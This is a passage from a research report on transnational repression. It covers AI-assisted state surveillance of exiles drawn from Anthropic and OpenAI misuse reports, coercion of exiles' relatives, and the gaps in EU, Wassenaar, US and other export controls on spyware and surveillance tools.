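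AI can now make spying on exiles cheaper by doing part of the work that used to require linguists, trained analysts and software engineers. The evidence is strongest for linguists, because without Claude the operator in the Syrian case would have needed at least one fluent speaker of the local dialect. The Malian case supports the claim for engineers. The evidence for analysts is weaker because it depends on Anthropic's before-and-after comparison of the religious affairs office.

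The second shift concerns the open information that diaspora communities leave on social media, in messaging groups, in public databases and on their organisations' websites. Reading most of it never required hacking, but it was scattered and in many languages. An AI model can compile it into a report on a person's friends, politics, whereabouts and weak points.

Third, language models can make surveillance routine, which may matter most in the long run. With a manual and a template, a few people can oversee daily surveillance without depending on one skilled officer. In October 2025, OpenAI saw only individual use. Within a year, Anthropic described a bureau that had written instructions for its staff. The difference may reflect a real change, but the companies also have different customers and may have looked for different things.

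The researchers also argue that the output can help a state follow people in person, coerce them, recruit informants among them and disrupt their organisations. The recruitment attempt in Syria is a direct example. For the other acts, the evidence includes information that would be useful but no proof that anyone carried them out. The researchers note that Anthropic's report does not show that any of the reconnaissance led to a physical attack.

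Klein told Sabin that AI makes state surveillance cheaper without fundamentally changing whom governments target, and that officials are "automating parts of the job within the intel apparatus". His company's report contains good evidence for this. Nearly all the operations targeted groups that the same governments had pursued for years, such as Hong Kong's democrats, Tibetans, Falun Gong and Iranian opponents of the regime. Another Iran-linked user, who used Claude to help profile hundreds of people in Israel and the Jewish diaspora, began with an existing list of targets.

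Harrison and Wisniak made a larger claim in May 2026, four months before Anthropic published its cases, calling AI one of transnational repression's "most powerful and invisible tools". They and Klein disagree partly about what it means to change a target. Klein is probably right about communities, because a government's enemies do not change when it buys new software, but he may be wrong about individuals. When analysts' time is scarce, a security service has to concentrate on leaders, editors and organisers, as the buyers of spyware still do. If compiling a file takes almost no work, the service can keep one on everybody who attends a meeting. The religious affairs operation profiled private citizens as well as cardinals, and the Iranian unit used a model to help choose which accounts to watch. These examples fit the idea that AI leads governments to watch a wider range of people, but they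 do not prove it, because nobody knows whom the same offices watched before they had Claude.

Schenkkan and Linzer's explanation of why governments go after exiles supports the same conclusion. One factor in it is a government's capacity to reach exiles, which cheaper surveillance raises. Some people who were not worth the effort before will become worth it, which would change who is targeted even if all of them belonged to communities the government already disliked.

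The cases support Deibert's forecast of greater speed and scale, but they don't show whether he was right about greater precision, because neither company measured how often the locations, political leanings or identities were right. The confidence ratings in the S2T system were the model's own estimates, and there is no sign that anyone checked them against the correct answers. In Wen and Li's experiments, the strongest models were usually right when they were highly confident, but those were different tasks with known answers.

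Mistakes may also be harder to notice in a well-written report. The Chinese bureaus told Claude which standpoint to take and which words to use, so its reports would tend to confirm what their readers already believed. A dossier that wrongly calls someone a separatist looks the same as a correct one, and the person it describes will never see it. Any relatives they have in China may be the first to find out about it.

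Pundyk and colleagues value Anthropic's report because earlier warnings about AI and transnational repression mostly extrapolated from what the technology could do. They also caution that the evidence is narrow, since it comes from one company over a short period, and that some of the attributions are uncertain. They think OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI may be encountering similar operations, but without standard reporting nobody can compare them. They propose that AI companies take on duties to disclose such cases and warn the communities concerned. OpenAI's cases broaden the evidence a little, because they come from a second company and show Chinese users with similar interests. Neither company can see the systems that governments run themselves, including the one in Bamako that is still writing dossiers.

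## From surveillance to pressure on exiles and their families

Information collected on an exile does harm only when someone acts on it. Governments can often do this without sending anyone abroad, because most exiles have left behind parents, siblings or children whom officials can pressure.

### Reaching an exile through relatives

Researchers call this method proxy punishment or coercion by proxy. Officers start with a name, which may come from a public speech, a stolen contact list, a face match or an informer. They can then look the person up in the state's own records, where an identity number usually leads to an address and the parents' names. They visit the family, ask what their son or daughter is doing abroad and make clear that it should stop. They may also make a parent phone the exile.

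*Going after the family*, a study that draws on 246 interviews with activists from Syria, Iran, Egypt and Libya, explains why states threaten exiles' relatives. This takes far fewer resources than reaching an exile whom another country's police protect, and it attracts less condemnation than a killing abroad. Host governments cannot prevent it. The state must know where the relatives live, however, so governments with weak control of their territory are less effective at it.

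A Syrian journalist in Turkey said that Syrian authorities arrested his brother and a colleague to make him come home, and that two years later the families learned both men had died in prison. In a 2017 internal survey at BBC Persian, 85 journalists, more than half the staff, said that Iranian officials had interrogated their relatives because of their reporting. Officials held one journalist's sister in solitary confinement for 17 days to force the journalist into an interrogation over Skype.

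Some governments try to capture exiles or recruit them as informers, as well as silence them. An editor at a Persian-language station believed that Iran had arrested his father to lure him to Turkey or Dubai, where agents could kidnap him. Safeguard Defenders' *Targeted in Türkiye*, which uses 93 survey responses and 17 interviews from 2022, lists threats against relatives, threats to block passport renewals and offers of money among the ways Chinese police get Uyghurs in Turkey to cooperate. VOA reported that, according to researchers, police had used one Uyghur's family to try to recruit him in Turkey. Chinese authorities detained and later sentenced his wife, two sons and three brothers.

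### What 105 targets of China reported

The International Consortium of Investigative Journalists (ICIJ) gathered many such accounts for *China Targets*, a 2025 investigation with 42 media partners. The reporters interviewed 105 people in 23 countries whom Chinese authorities had targeted, including mainland and Hong Kong dissidents, Uyghurs and Tibetans.

| What interviewees reported | People (of 105) |
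|---|---|
| Police or state security intimidated and questioned their relatives | About half |
| They believed that Chinese officials or proxies had followed or spied on them | 60 |
| An online smear campaign | 27 |
| Threats or assaults by civilian supporters of the Communist Party | 22 |
| Suspicious messages or hacking attempts | 19 |

Interviewees reported pressure involving relatives far more often than hacking, although some may have been hacked without noticing. The figures do not show how common the pressure is among Chinese people abroad, because ICIJ chose interviewees who had already been targeted. ICIJ said in a description of its methods that its reporters checked the accounts against evidence such as secret recordings of police interrogations and messages from security officers.

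ICIJ also compared the accounts with a leaked 2013 police presentation from a county in Xinjiang. The presentation lists 18 ways to control "key individuals", including the "emotional influence of kinship" and "pulling the ladder out of the house", which means barring activists from returning. In one recording, an officer told the parent of someone in the United States that if their child kept writing about politics, the child would either never enter China again or never be allowed to leave. The presentation deals with domestic security and does not order police to use these methods abroad, but its resemblance to the accounts suggests that they extended familiar methods to people there.

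Jiang Shengda, an artist in Paris who leads a group of Chinese activists, learned days before Xi Jinping's visit in May 2024 that plain-clothes officers had been visiting his parents for months. On the day of a rally, officers demanded that his father meet them in the middle of the night. Jiang spoke at the rally anyway. He said police had also visited other members' families, and some of those members had left the group.

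Jiang protested openly, so the police hardly needed technology to learn his name. It is less clear how they kept track of Nuria Zyden, a Uyghur in Dublin. In October 2024 she attended a World Uyghur Congress meeting in Sarajevo, where two Chinese men filmed the delegates. Soon afterwards her mother, who had not spoken to her for ten years, called to ask why she had gone. The men may have reported her, but nobody has identified them, and an informer or a hacked phone could also explain the call. According to the researcher Adrian Zenz, Chinese officers keep a database of people linked to the Congress and their relatives, so once they had her name, they could easily have found her mother.

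CIVICUS's *Democratic states have been slow to recognise Chinese transnational repression* reports that several people interviewed by ICIJ said officers went to their families within hours of a protest. That speed suggests that someone was watching the protests closely, but it does not show whether they used software.

China denies all of this. Liu Pengyu, a spokesperson for its Washington embassy, told ICIJ that the allegations were "groundless" and that there was no "reaching beyond borders" to target dissidents. Hong Kong's Security Bureau was more open about its aims, saying it would "take every measure" against people abroad whom it suspects of national security offences, including cutting off their funding. In February 2025, two days after the exiled Hong Kong activist Carmen Lau joined a protest in London, Hong Kong police took her aunt and uncle in for about five hours of questioning.

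### A harassment campaign in a user's status reports

Exiles rarely see how officials plan such campaigns, but OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (February 2026) provides an inside account. The company had banned a ChatGPT account that it linked to a person associated with Chinese law enforcement. The user mostly asked ChatGPT to edit regular status reports on "cyber special operations", covert campaigns against the Communist Party's critics in China and abroad.

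In mid-October 2025 the user also asked ChatGPT to help plan a campaign to discredit Sanae Takaichi, now Japan's prime minister, who had criticised human rights conditions in Inner Mongolia. ChatGPT refused. At the end of the month the user asked it to polish a progress report on what was clearly the same campaign, which the operators had evidently gone ahead with without ChatGPT's help.

A campaign against a Japanese politician is foreign interference, but many of the reports concerned Chinese dissidents abroad. They mentioned 300 operators in the user's province, similar teams in other provinces, thousands of accounts and activity on more than 300 foreign platforms. They also mentioned over 100 tactics, such as flooding critical discussions with irrelevant posts, reporting dissidents' accounts for invented violations, hacking their livestreams and targeting their families and mental health.

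Some tactics went beyond social media. In China, plain-clothes officers put up hostile posters near the homes of one critic's relatives, photographed them and spread the pictures online as if they were genuine. Operators posing as US immigration officials warned a dissident, apparently in the United States, that the dissident's public statements had broken the law. Others forged US county court documents to persuade a platform to remove content, but did not complete the attempt.

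The user also described teams using AI for monitoring, profiling, translation and writing. According to one report, the teams had experimented with the Chinese language models DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen2.5 and with YOLOv8, which detects objects in images. OpenAI could not confirm this, but it did look for public traces of the campaigns.

| What the user described | What OpenAI found |
|---|---|
| A new hashtag attacking Takaichi | The hashtag, with matching memes, on several platforms from late October 2025 |
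| A false announcement that the dissident Jie Lijian had died | A 2023 Voice of America report on mass-posted obituaries and gravestones, and an X account that posted an obituary that August |
| A website with personal details of over 20 dissidents | A site that OpenAI had exposed in 2024, with the same unusual name in its logo |
| Mass complaints against the dissident Hui Bo on X, and dozens of lookalike accounts | Restrictions on Hui's account, and lookalikes above it in search results |
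| Fake dissident accounts on Bluesky | Five accounts in Hui's name, all created on 5 December 2024 |
| The fake immigration officials and forged court papers | No public trace |

Anyone who followed the news could have known about the website and the false death. The Takaichi hashtag is better evidence that the user had inside knowledge, because hardly anyone had seen it. No YouTube video in the campaign had more than four views when OpenAI checked.

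The staffing figures come only from the user, and officials may exaggerate in reports to their superiors. However, some of the reports recorded poor results. Of more than 50,000 posts the unit made on Western platforms, fewer than 150 received over 300 shares or comments. The user also claimed that some dissidents had lost followers, posted less or given up. OpenAI could not test most of those claims, but Hui and Li Ying ("Teacher Li"), another target, were still active on X at the end of November 2025. The public posts probably achieved little, but contacting dissidents directly or getting their accounts restricted may have done more harm because neither needs an audience.

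AI played a modest part in the activity OpenAI could see. None of the online content OpenAI found appeared to come from ChatGPT, which the user used mainly for copy editing.

### Fear, caution and withdrawal

Ivetta Sergeeva and Emil Kamalov surveyed more than 2,500 Russian emigrants in 2022. Over 60% were somewhat or very afraid of transnational repression, and 9% had no such fear. *Transnational Repression, Discrimination, and Well-Being Among Russian Emigrants*, a summary from Stanford's research centre CDDRL, reports that the more fearful also felt sadder and less happy, but were no less satisfied with their lives overall. This is a correlation, and the unhappiness may cause the fear as well as result from it.

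Benson's *Transnational Repression of Hong Kongers in the UK Is Disturbingly Common* describes a March 2026 survey by Hong Kong Watch, the advocacy group where he works. Two-thirds of respondents felt at risk, 42% avoided public events for that reason, and 86% thought that attending one would endanger relatives in Hong Kong. Hong Kong Watch says it surveyed over 1,000 people but does not explain how it found them. If politically active people were more likely to answer, the percentages are too high for Hong Kongers in general.

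A person does not have to be under surveillance to feel its effects. The Citizen Lab's *No Escape* (2024) draws on interviews with 85 exiled and diaspora women from 24 countries of origin. One, an Azerbaijani journalist in the United States, heard breathing on calls to contacts back home and took it as a deliberate signal that someone was listening. The women described isolation, emotional distress and damaged careers. Many carried on with their activism, but the Citizen Lab recruited mainly active human rights defenders and journalists, and warned that it might have missed people who had given up. It also did not verify who was behind the attacks.

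Researchers disagree about how often fear makes exiles give up activism. Friedrich-Ebert-Stiftung's *Living under Transnational Authoritarianism* (2025) draws on 82 interviews with anti-war Russians in six countries. Many had cut back their activism, and some had deleted accounts or stopped donating to sensitive causes. A woman in Serbia put off applying for a passport because the consulate would learn where she lived. Zavadskaya and Turchenko's *When transnational activism fails* analysed 413 interviews with Russian migrants in 30 countries and found that fear of repression made people more careful but did not directly cause them to quit. People quit because of burnout, disillusionment, or a belief that guests in a country, and citizens of an aggressor state, should stay out of politics.

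The two findings are compatible if most frightened people do less without stopping altogether. The host country probably matters too. The 82 Russians were interviewed in countries such as Kazakhstan, Georgia and Turkey, where some of them feared that the authorities might help Moscow. CDDRL's *How Transnational Repression Impacts Exiled Opposition* (2025) reports that Russian emigrants were more willing to donate to a hypothetical organisation if Russia had outlawed it, apparently because they took the ban as a sign that the organisation was effective. The effect was weaker in countries friendly to Russia.

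*Going after the family* adds two personal factors, political commitment and connections in the host country. People with little of either went silent. Those with strong commitment but few connections stayed active while cutting ties with home and censoring themselves. In *How do the Global South Diasporas Mobilize for Transnational Political Change?* (2026), some Bangladeshi emigrants with no large online following also described deleting their political posts before visiting home.

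The Russian results may not apply to groups under heavier pressure. *We know you better than you know yourself* (Tobin and Elimä, 2023) concludes that transnational repression affects the whole Uyghur diaspora and severely restricts its freedom of speech and association. There is also little evidence on cause and effect. Nugumanova, Kamalov and Sergeeva note in *Exposure to Transnational Repression and Political Engagement* that most studies are qualitative, and propose following the same Russian exiles over time to see whether those who experience repression, or hear of it from friends, then withdraw.

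### How strongly surveillance is linked to physical harm

To link a government's surveillance of someone to that person's later death or disappearance, investigators need to show both that the surveillance took place and that the attackers used the information. Ideally, they would also show that the attackers would have failed without it. The public evidence in the best-known cases does not go that far.

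*Going after the family* describes Pegasus as a tool for tracking activists "like Jamal Khashoggi", but the Citizen Lab identified the infection on the phone of his friend Omar Abdulaziz. Abdulaziz has argued that the hacking played a major part in Khashoggi's murder. It could have, because the two men's private messages may have convinced Saudi officials that Khashoggi was a threat. But the killers did not need spyware to find him, because he went to the Saudi consulate for papers he needed to marry, and staff there knew when he was coming back. Saudi Arabia blamed agents who had exceeded their orders, and its crown prince denied ordering the killing. NSO has denied that its technology was connected to the murder.

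The First Wap archive shows that someone tracked associates of the Rwandan exile Patrick Karegeya before his murder in a Johannesburg hotel. The tracking could have helped the killers follow his movements, but he had reportedly gone to the hotel to meet an acquaintance, so they may have lured him there. Rwanda denies involvement.

A British case provides stronger proof of both spying and a plan to force someone's return, because it went to trial. On 7 May 2026 a London court convicted Peter Wai, a UK immigration official, and Bill Yuen, who managed the office of Hong Kong's trade mission, of assisting a foreign intelligence service. Benson reports that they used Wai's access to sensitive information to watch Hong Kong dissidents, and tried to seize a woman and return her to China. The woman was a fraud suspect, not one of the dissidents. The two men relied on contacts and Wai's access, so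 restrictions on surveillance exports would not have stopped them.

Some abductions require very little surveillance, because a government that has the cooperation of the host country's police can ask them to find someone. The Ugandan opposition politician Kizza Besigye disappeared in November 2024 while in Kenya for a book launch. Kenya initially denied helping Uganda to seize him, but its foreign minister later admitted that it had helped, according to Freedom House.

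Governments can also force people to return without finding them. ICIJ examined about 50 cases in which China pursued people through Interpol, the international police organisation, and found that the authorities had arrested relatives in China to pressure the targets.

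## What export control law covers

Export control law applies to tools that cross a border, if a control list names them or a catch-all control covers the sale. Once a company applies for a licence, officials use separate criteria to decide whether to grant it. The law does not apply to an officer who questions an exile's parents, or to an Interpol notice.

### Five kinds of listed tool

Before 2012, the Wassenaar and EU lists covered surveillance tools only incidentally, through entries on encryption. The Wassenaar states have since added five categories, and the EU has copied each into its own list about a year later. Bromley and Maletta consider "dual-use" a misnomer for these tools, because companies design them solely for police and intelligence agencies.

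The 2012 entry covers equipment that picks up mobile communications over the air, including the content of calls and messages, data about them, and the identity numbers of phones. According to the Council of the European Union's *Guidelines on the export of cyber-surveillance items under Article 5* (2024), the Libyan regime's use of interception tools prompted the entry. It covers the IMSI catcher, a device that imitates a phone mast so that nearby phones connect to it, but not signalling systems like First Wap's Altamides, which intercept no radio signal. The US senator Ron Wyden has proposed adding such systems to the Wassenaar list. In October 2024 the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI) thought this was unlikely soon because of political divisions among the members.

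One of two export control entries added in 2013 covers systems that monitor internet traffic on a large carrier's network, such as a country's backbone. The system must extract and index data from that traffic, search it by "hard selectors" (personal details such as a name, email address or phone number) and map who is connected to whom. The entry covers a system that a government could install on its national network to find everyone who writes to an exile newspaper. It does not cover a program that collects posts from social media, because it applies only to data from an internet provider's core network.

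The other 2013 entry matters most to exiles, because it concerns spyware. It defines "intrusion software" as software designed or modified to evade a device's monitoring tools or defeat its protections, in order to extract or alter data or take control of the device. The entry controls the systems that generate, deliver and command this software, such as the servers and operator's console that a spyware vendor installs for a customer. It does not control the software itself, so a victim who carries an infected phone across a border does not need a licence. It also does not cover hackers for hire, who break into accounts themselves and send the client only what they find, unless a listed item crosses a border in the process.

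In 2019 the Wassenaar states added to their control list software that police use to analyse communications obtained from a phone or internet company. The entry covers programs in police monitoring centres that map a suspect's contacts or track their movements, but it does not cover the phone company equipment that isolates the calls and sends them to the police.

The other 2019 entry covers forensic tools that get past a device's access controls and extract raw data. Police use these tools on phones in their possession, so the tools affect exiles mainly when officers seize a relative's phone. The entry does not cover tools that copy only unprotected data. Bromley and Maletta cite reports of companies selling forensic products that fell outside the technical definition and so did not need a licence.

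Each entry on the Wassenaar control list describes technical features, so companies can check their products against it, but a product that lacks one of the features is not covered. Adding or changing an entry requires the agreement of all 42 Wassenaar states, including Russia, and that agreement has been harder to reach since Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022. In September 2025 the European Commission responded by adding items to the EU list that the international groups had not agreed on, which it had never done before. It could do the same for surveillance tools.

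### The dispute over intrusion software

The 2013 definition of intrusion software describes a technique without mentioning its purpose. Spies use programs that evade detection and defeat protections, but so do security testers hired to attack a bank's network and report its weak points. Researchers also share such code when they report a flaw to the company that has to fix it. Researchers objected that the new entry would require licences for this work, much of which is urgent and crosses borders.

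The EU adopted the entry in 2014 without much dispute. The United States took much longer, as Korzak (2025) recounts in *Regulating Commercial Spyware Through Export Controls*. In 2015 the Commerce Department proposed a rule to put the entry into American law, but the government dropped it that year after companies, researchers and non-governmental organisations criticised it as far too broad. American negotiators then went back to the Wassenaar group, which agreed amendments to the text in 2016 and 2017. The United States adopted the amended entry in 2021, eight years after the original. Korzak argues that cybersecurity concerns drowned out the original human rights concerns in the American debate for several years.

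The 2017 notes exempt vulnerability disclosure (reporting a flaw so that someone can fix it) and responding to a cyber attack. The exemptions apply to technical information and do not mention testing tools or exploits (code that takes advantage of a flaw). *Good Practice Guide on Applying Export Controls* (Bromley and Brockmann, 2026), a SIPRI publication for governments, reports that some governments require licences for exploits. A representative of a company that develops exploits for spyware told Bromley and Brockmann that the controls covered its exports.

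The researchers were right to object, because the 2013 wording did describe much of their ordinary work. The amendments dealt with the most urgent part of their objection and still let governments control the trade in exploits, which spyware vendors need to get into up-to-date phones. But companies and researchers still say they cannot tell whether the entry covers an exploit written to test a client's defences. Only Britain has published guidance specifically on this entry, and that guidance dates from 2015.

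### How the EU defines a cyber-surveillance item

The EU began revising its export rules in 2011. The Commission proposed controls on biometric tools, such as face recognition, but industry and some member states resisted. The revised rules, *Regulation (EU) 2021/821 of the European Parliament and of the Council*, took effect in September 2021 and apply directly in every member state.

Under the regulation, a cyber-surveillance item is a dual-use item "specially designed to enable the covert surveillance of natural persons", meaning people rather than companies. It must do this by monitoring, extracting, collecting or analysing data from information and telecommunication systems.

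Under the Council of the European Union's guidelines, which the Commission issued as a recommendation in October 2024, a product is "specially designed" for covert surveillance if that was the main purpose of its development, even if it has other uses. Surveillance is covert when the person being watched has no objective reason to expect it. Products for purely commercial purposes, such as billing, marketing or network security, generally fall outside the definition.

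It is unclear how face search fits this definition. Under the guidelines, a street camera is not a cyber-surveillance item because it does not take data from an information system, but software that analyses stored video could be one. SIPRI doubts that the definition would cover many of the most worrying uses, because they rely on visible cameras. The guidelines partly address this, because surveillance can also count as covert when someone uses a person's data for a purpose that person does not know about. A ministry that searches its passport photographs for faces from a protest would seem to be doing that. The bigger obstacle is the main-purpose test, because much face recognition software also unlocks phones or checks travellers at borders.

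The guidelines note that police, employers and advertisers all use location tracking, but do not specify which products count. Webloc, the advertising-intelligence tool, would probably pass the main-purpose test because its sellers market it to police and security agencies. EU law would still not apply to a sale from Israel or the United States, where Webloc's developer and current seller are based.

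### What the exporter has to know

Article 5 of the regulation contains the catch-all control for unlisted cyber-surveillance items. It can apply to a sale in several ways, each requiring a different degree of knowledge.

| Who acts | What they must know or suspect about the buyer's use | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| National authority | The item is or may be intended for a prohibited use | It tells the exporter that the sale needs a licence |
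| Exporter | It is aware, from its own checks, that the item is intended for a prohibited use | It must notify the authority, which decides whether to require a licence |
| Exporter, in states that have passed a stricter rule | It has grounds for suspecting a prohibited use | It must apply for a licence |
| All member states together | They agree that essentially identical sales should need a licence | The Commission publishes the requirement |

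The prohibited uses are internal repression and serious violations of human rights and of the law of armed conflict.

Under the guidelines, an exporter is "aware" only if it has positive knowledge of the planned misuse. Knowing that misuse is possible is not enough. The exporter must take steps to learn about the buyer, so it cannot simply avoid finding out. The guidelines list red flags, such as marketing material that mentions covert surveillance, reports of abuse involving a similar product, or a buyer with obvious links to a government that has a record of repression. But a company can find several red flags and still lack positive knowledge of how the buyer will use the product. In most member states, it then has no duty to report its concerns to anyone.

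The stricter standard, "grounds for suspecting", would close much of this gap. By October 2024 only five member states had adopted it, and member states had never used the joint procedure. As of March 2026, Bromley and Brockmann knew of no report of an authority imposing a licence requirement under Article 5 or of a company notifying an authority. Licensing correspondence is usually confidential, so either may have happened without being reported. SIPRI thinks exporters are unsure how to apply the control. Businesses had asked for practical examples and case studies, but the final guidelines contain neither.

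The wording also fits transnational repression poorly. "Internal repression" suggests repression within a government's own borders, and neither the article nor the guidelines mention exiles. The second ground, serious human rights violations, is a better basis for refusing a sale to a government that targets its critics abroad. Under the guidelines, a violation can be serious without being widespread if it affects the victim severely enough. One of the red flags is information that someone has used the item for unlawful surveillance of an EU citizen. This would cover an exile in Berlin who has gained EU citizenship but not one who has not.

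### Brokers, technical support and sales inside the EU

Human rights play a smaller part in the European Union's rules on services than in its rules on goods and software. An EU-based broker that arranges a sale of listed spyware between two countries outside the EU needs a licence if the authorities say that the spyware may be for weapons of mass destruction or certain military uses, and must notify them if it knows of such a use itself. A risk of internal repression does not trigger either requirement. The rules on technical assistance, such as training and repairs, have the same limit, and they exempt the minimum support needed to install and run a product that already has an export licence.

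These gaps matter because spyware vendors support customers for years and often sell through companies in several countries. Germany has gone further than EU law by controlling technical support for surveillance tools that a company has already exported. Software updates differ from technical support because sending controlled software abroad electronically is itself an export.

EU export controls mostly don't cover sales between member states. A separate, shorter list names sensitive items that need a licence even when sent to another member state, but it includes none of the five surveillance categories. An Italian vendor therefore needs a licence to sell spyware to Serbia but not normally to Greece. This gap matters because a European customer is suspected of being behind the Pegasus attacks on Russian and Belarusian exiles, although Pegasus comes from Israel. Bromley and Maletta recommend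 adding surveillance tools to the shorter list.

### The duty to consider human rights

Article 15 of the regulation lists what national officials must consider when deciding on a licence: international commitments, sanctions, foreign and security policy, the intended use, and the risk that the item will end up with someone else. Human rights are not named in the article and are covered only through its reference to the EU's 2008 common position on arms exports and through the preamble, under which authorities should consider in particular the risk of repression when dealing with cyber-surveillance items.

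Human Rights Watch's *Looking the Other Way* (2026) argues that a duty to "consider" a country's record is too weak to prevent exports to governments likely to abuse the product. That is a fair reading of Article 15, but the common position requires member states to refuse a licence if there is a clear risk that the buyer might use the item for internal repression or other serious human rights violations. Since April 2025, this has included items that might "facilitate" such acts. The change matters for surveillance because spyware can help police find the people they want to detain.

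Two weaknesses remain. First, national officials judge whether a risk is clear, and they differ in how much evidence they want. In many countries an exporter can challenge a refusal in court, where the government may have to defend its assessment. Second, Bromley and Brockmann note that the common position's criteria apply to dual-use exports only when the buyer is an army, a police force or a similar body. They might not cover a private contractor that spies for a government.

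The Commission was due to start evaluating the regulation in September 2026 and told Human Rights Watch that it might begin as early as May. Human Rights Watch wants exporters to carry out and publish thorough risk assessments. It also wants sellers of listed products to report signs of misuse, because the duty to notify in Article 5 covers only unlisted products.

### American, British and Swiss rules

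The United States controls dual-use exports through the Export Administration Regulations, whose control list includes the Wassenaar entries. A licence exception lets companies send cybersecurity items to most destinations without applying for a licence, for purposes such as reporting flaws and responding to attacks. Since 2020 the Commerce Department has been able to consider human rights when it reviews a licence application for any item, a wider power than in the EU, where the criteria depend on the type of buyer. This power applies only to products that need a licence. In July 2024 the department proposed requiring licences for face recognition systems specially designed for mass surveillance and crowd scanning, which Bromley and Maletta still described as a proposal in September 2025.

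Switzerland has a clearer rule on refusals than the EU. Since 2015, its officials have had to refuse a permit for internet or mobile surveillance goods if they have reason to believe the final recipient will use them for repression. Switzerland also requires companies that provide security services abroad to notify the authorities, a rule that could cover hackers for hire who work for a foreign state.

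Britain widened its military catch-all control in 2022 to cover unlisted items for the police, security and intelligence services of countries under an arms embargo, and added China to the list of those countries. The control depends on who the buyer is, so officials do not have to show that the buyer plans any abuse. A British official told Bromley and Brockmann that the government had used the control to catch exports of surveillance technology. The control does not cover exports to the many governments that pursue exiles but are not under an embargo.

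### Israel, China and countries outside the agreements

Israel does not belong to the Wassenaar Arrangement but has written its dual-use list into national law. Korzak reports that Israel's controls on intrusion software are looser than those the Wassenaar states agreed in 2013. Israel's licensing decisions matter a great deal because many spyware makers are based there. Of the 43 that Bromley and Maletta identified in August 2025, 11 were in Israel, more than in any other country. Italy had nine and India five, and both are Wassenaar members.

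About 21 other states, including Singapore and the United Arab Emirates, apply the Wassenaar or EU list without belonging to the Wassenaar group. Together, Bromley and Maletta's figures show that 41 of the 43 spyware makers were in countries that applied one of the lists, at least formally. The other two were in China. The true share in countries applying a list is probably lower, because the researchers had fewer sources on China and Russia.

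Geographical gaps are therefore not the main reason that governments that pursue exiles can still buy spyware. A country that adopts a control list commits to requiring licences for certain products, but not to refusing any. The Wassenaar Arrangement recommends that its members consider human rights when they export conventional weapons, but it has no equivalent recommendation for dual-use items. Azerbaijan and Kazakhstan, both suspected users of Pegasus, apply the EU's list but do not have to follow the EU's human rights criteria. Israel does not have to follow those criteria either.

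China has not agreed to the Wassenaar or EU rules, and Bromley and Maletta counted ten companies there that make the types of surveillance tool they studied. Indonesia, where First Wap is based, is also not on Bromley and Brockmann's list of states that apply either set of controls.

Companies can also move. After the Wassenaar states added intrusion software to their control list, FinFisher reportedly shifted its spyware work to offices in countries outside the group. Other vendors stayed, and one European maker of network surveillance systems said that export controls could bring it political and economic support from its government.

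### Which rules apply to which tools

The table compares the main tools for tracking and identifying exiles with these rules. The Article 5 column is an interpretation of the definition and the guidelines, because no authority is known to have applied the article.

| Tool | Wassenaar and EU lists | EU catch-all control (Article 5) | Other rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commercial spyware | Yes, for the systems that deliver and control it | Not needed for listed systems | US human rights review of licences |
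| Hackers for hire | Only if a listed item or controlled assistance crosses a border | Only if an item crosses a border | German control on technical support, Swiss law on security services |
| IMSI catcher | Yes | Not needed | Swiss ban on exports for repression |
| Location tracking through phone networks | No | Probably, if the seller exports from the EU | None specific to it |
| Advertising intelligence | No | Possibly, if the product is mainly for covert surveillance | US and EU rules on personal data |
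| People-search records | No | No, because they are data and not a surveillance product | US limits on sales to certain countries |
| Face search | No | Possibly, but many products have other main purposes | US proposal of 2024 |
| Social media monitoring | No | Doubtful for public posts, which anyone can expect others to read | None specific to it |
| Phone forensics | Yes, if it defeats the lock and extracts raw data | Possibly, for tools below that standard | US human rights review of licences |

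Export control lists cover tools for getting into a device or intercepting its traffic much better than tools that use existing data to find and identify people. This gap is largely deliberate, as most states have refused to require export licenses for tools of open surveillance, such as face recognition and social media analysis, for fear of disrupting legitimate trade. The boundary made more sense when covert interception was the main way to learn about someone abroad.

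### The Pall Mall Process

The most active international effort now focuses on the tools that the lists already cover best. France and Britain launched the Pall Mall Process in February 2024 to address "commercial cyber intrusion capabilities", and in April 2025 it produced a voluntary code of practice for states. The code does not define the term, but officials have said it means spyware, hacking services, and software flaws and exploits. An earlier American initiative, whose code of conduct 25 states endorsed in 2023, referred to surveillance tools in general, so it could also cover location tracking and face search. Bromley and Maletta doubt that the Trump administration will keep leading that initiative.

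States that endorse the Pall Mall code promise to consider the risk of repression and serious human rights abuses when they license exports. They also promise to approve sales only to a specific user for a defined, lawful purpose. By March 2026, 27 states had endorsed it, including the United States, Italy and Germany. Israel, India, China and the United Arab Emirates had not. By Bromley and Maletta's count, only about a third of spyware makers were in endorsing states.

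Bromley and Brockmann wrote their guide, with British government funding, to help these states keep their promises. They want governments to broaden Article 5 to cover intrusion tools outside the EU list, and to publish guidance on which products need a licence. They also want licensing criteria to specify what oversight a buyer's country must have over its police and intelligence services. Officials would then consider whether anyone could stop a ministry from misusing the tools, rather than whether it promises not to. The criteria would also give them a firmer basis for refusing a buyer with no public record of abuse.

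Another proposal concerns the declaration that a buyer signs. EU states share a template for the small arms trade but have none for spyware, and one official told Bromley and Brockmann that their government was considering special wording. The declaration can limit who uses the product, how and where, so it could forbid using spyware on phones in other countries. Enforcing that promise would be difficult. The guide suggests checking after delivery by watching for media reports, gathering information through embassies and requiring the exporter to report diversion, but most of these checks work only once somebody has noticed the misuse.

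## What governments have licensed and refused

Export control law gives national officials wide discretion, so the best way to judge it is by the exports they have allowed. Officials disclose little about individual decisions, but the European Commission publishes EU-wide totals for surveillance tools.

### The EU totals since 2015

Bromley and Maletta compiled the figures up to 2022. The last two rows come from the European Commission's *Report from the Commission to the European Parliament and the Council* (2026).

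| Year and what the row counts | Phone interception equipment | Internet monitoring systems | Spyware systems | Software for analysing communications | All surveillance tools | Refusals |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2015, licences | 98 | 10 | 7 | Not yet listed | 115 | – |
| 2016, licences | 111 | 3 | 25 | Not yet listed | 139 | 17 |
| 2017, licences | 168 | 8 | 16 | Not yet listed | 192 | 34 |
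| 2018, licences | 127 | 20 | 13 | Not yet listed | 160 | – |
| 2019, licences | 31 | 5 | 8 | Not yet listed | 44 | 81 |
| 2020, licences | 24 | 3 | 10 | Not yet listed | 37 | 32 |
| 2021, licences | 96 | 1 | 11 | 6 | 115 | 35 |
| 2022, applications | 216 | 16 | 20 | 28 | 288 | 37 |
| 2023, licences | – | – | – | – | 330 | 20 |
| 2024, applications | 233 | – | 18 | 46 | 320 | 13 |

A dash marks a missing figure. The totals also include forensic tools and, from 2022, a few other items. Part of the jump between 2021 and 2022 comes from the switch from counting licences to counting applications. The numbers may be too low, because only 14 member states sent data for 2022.

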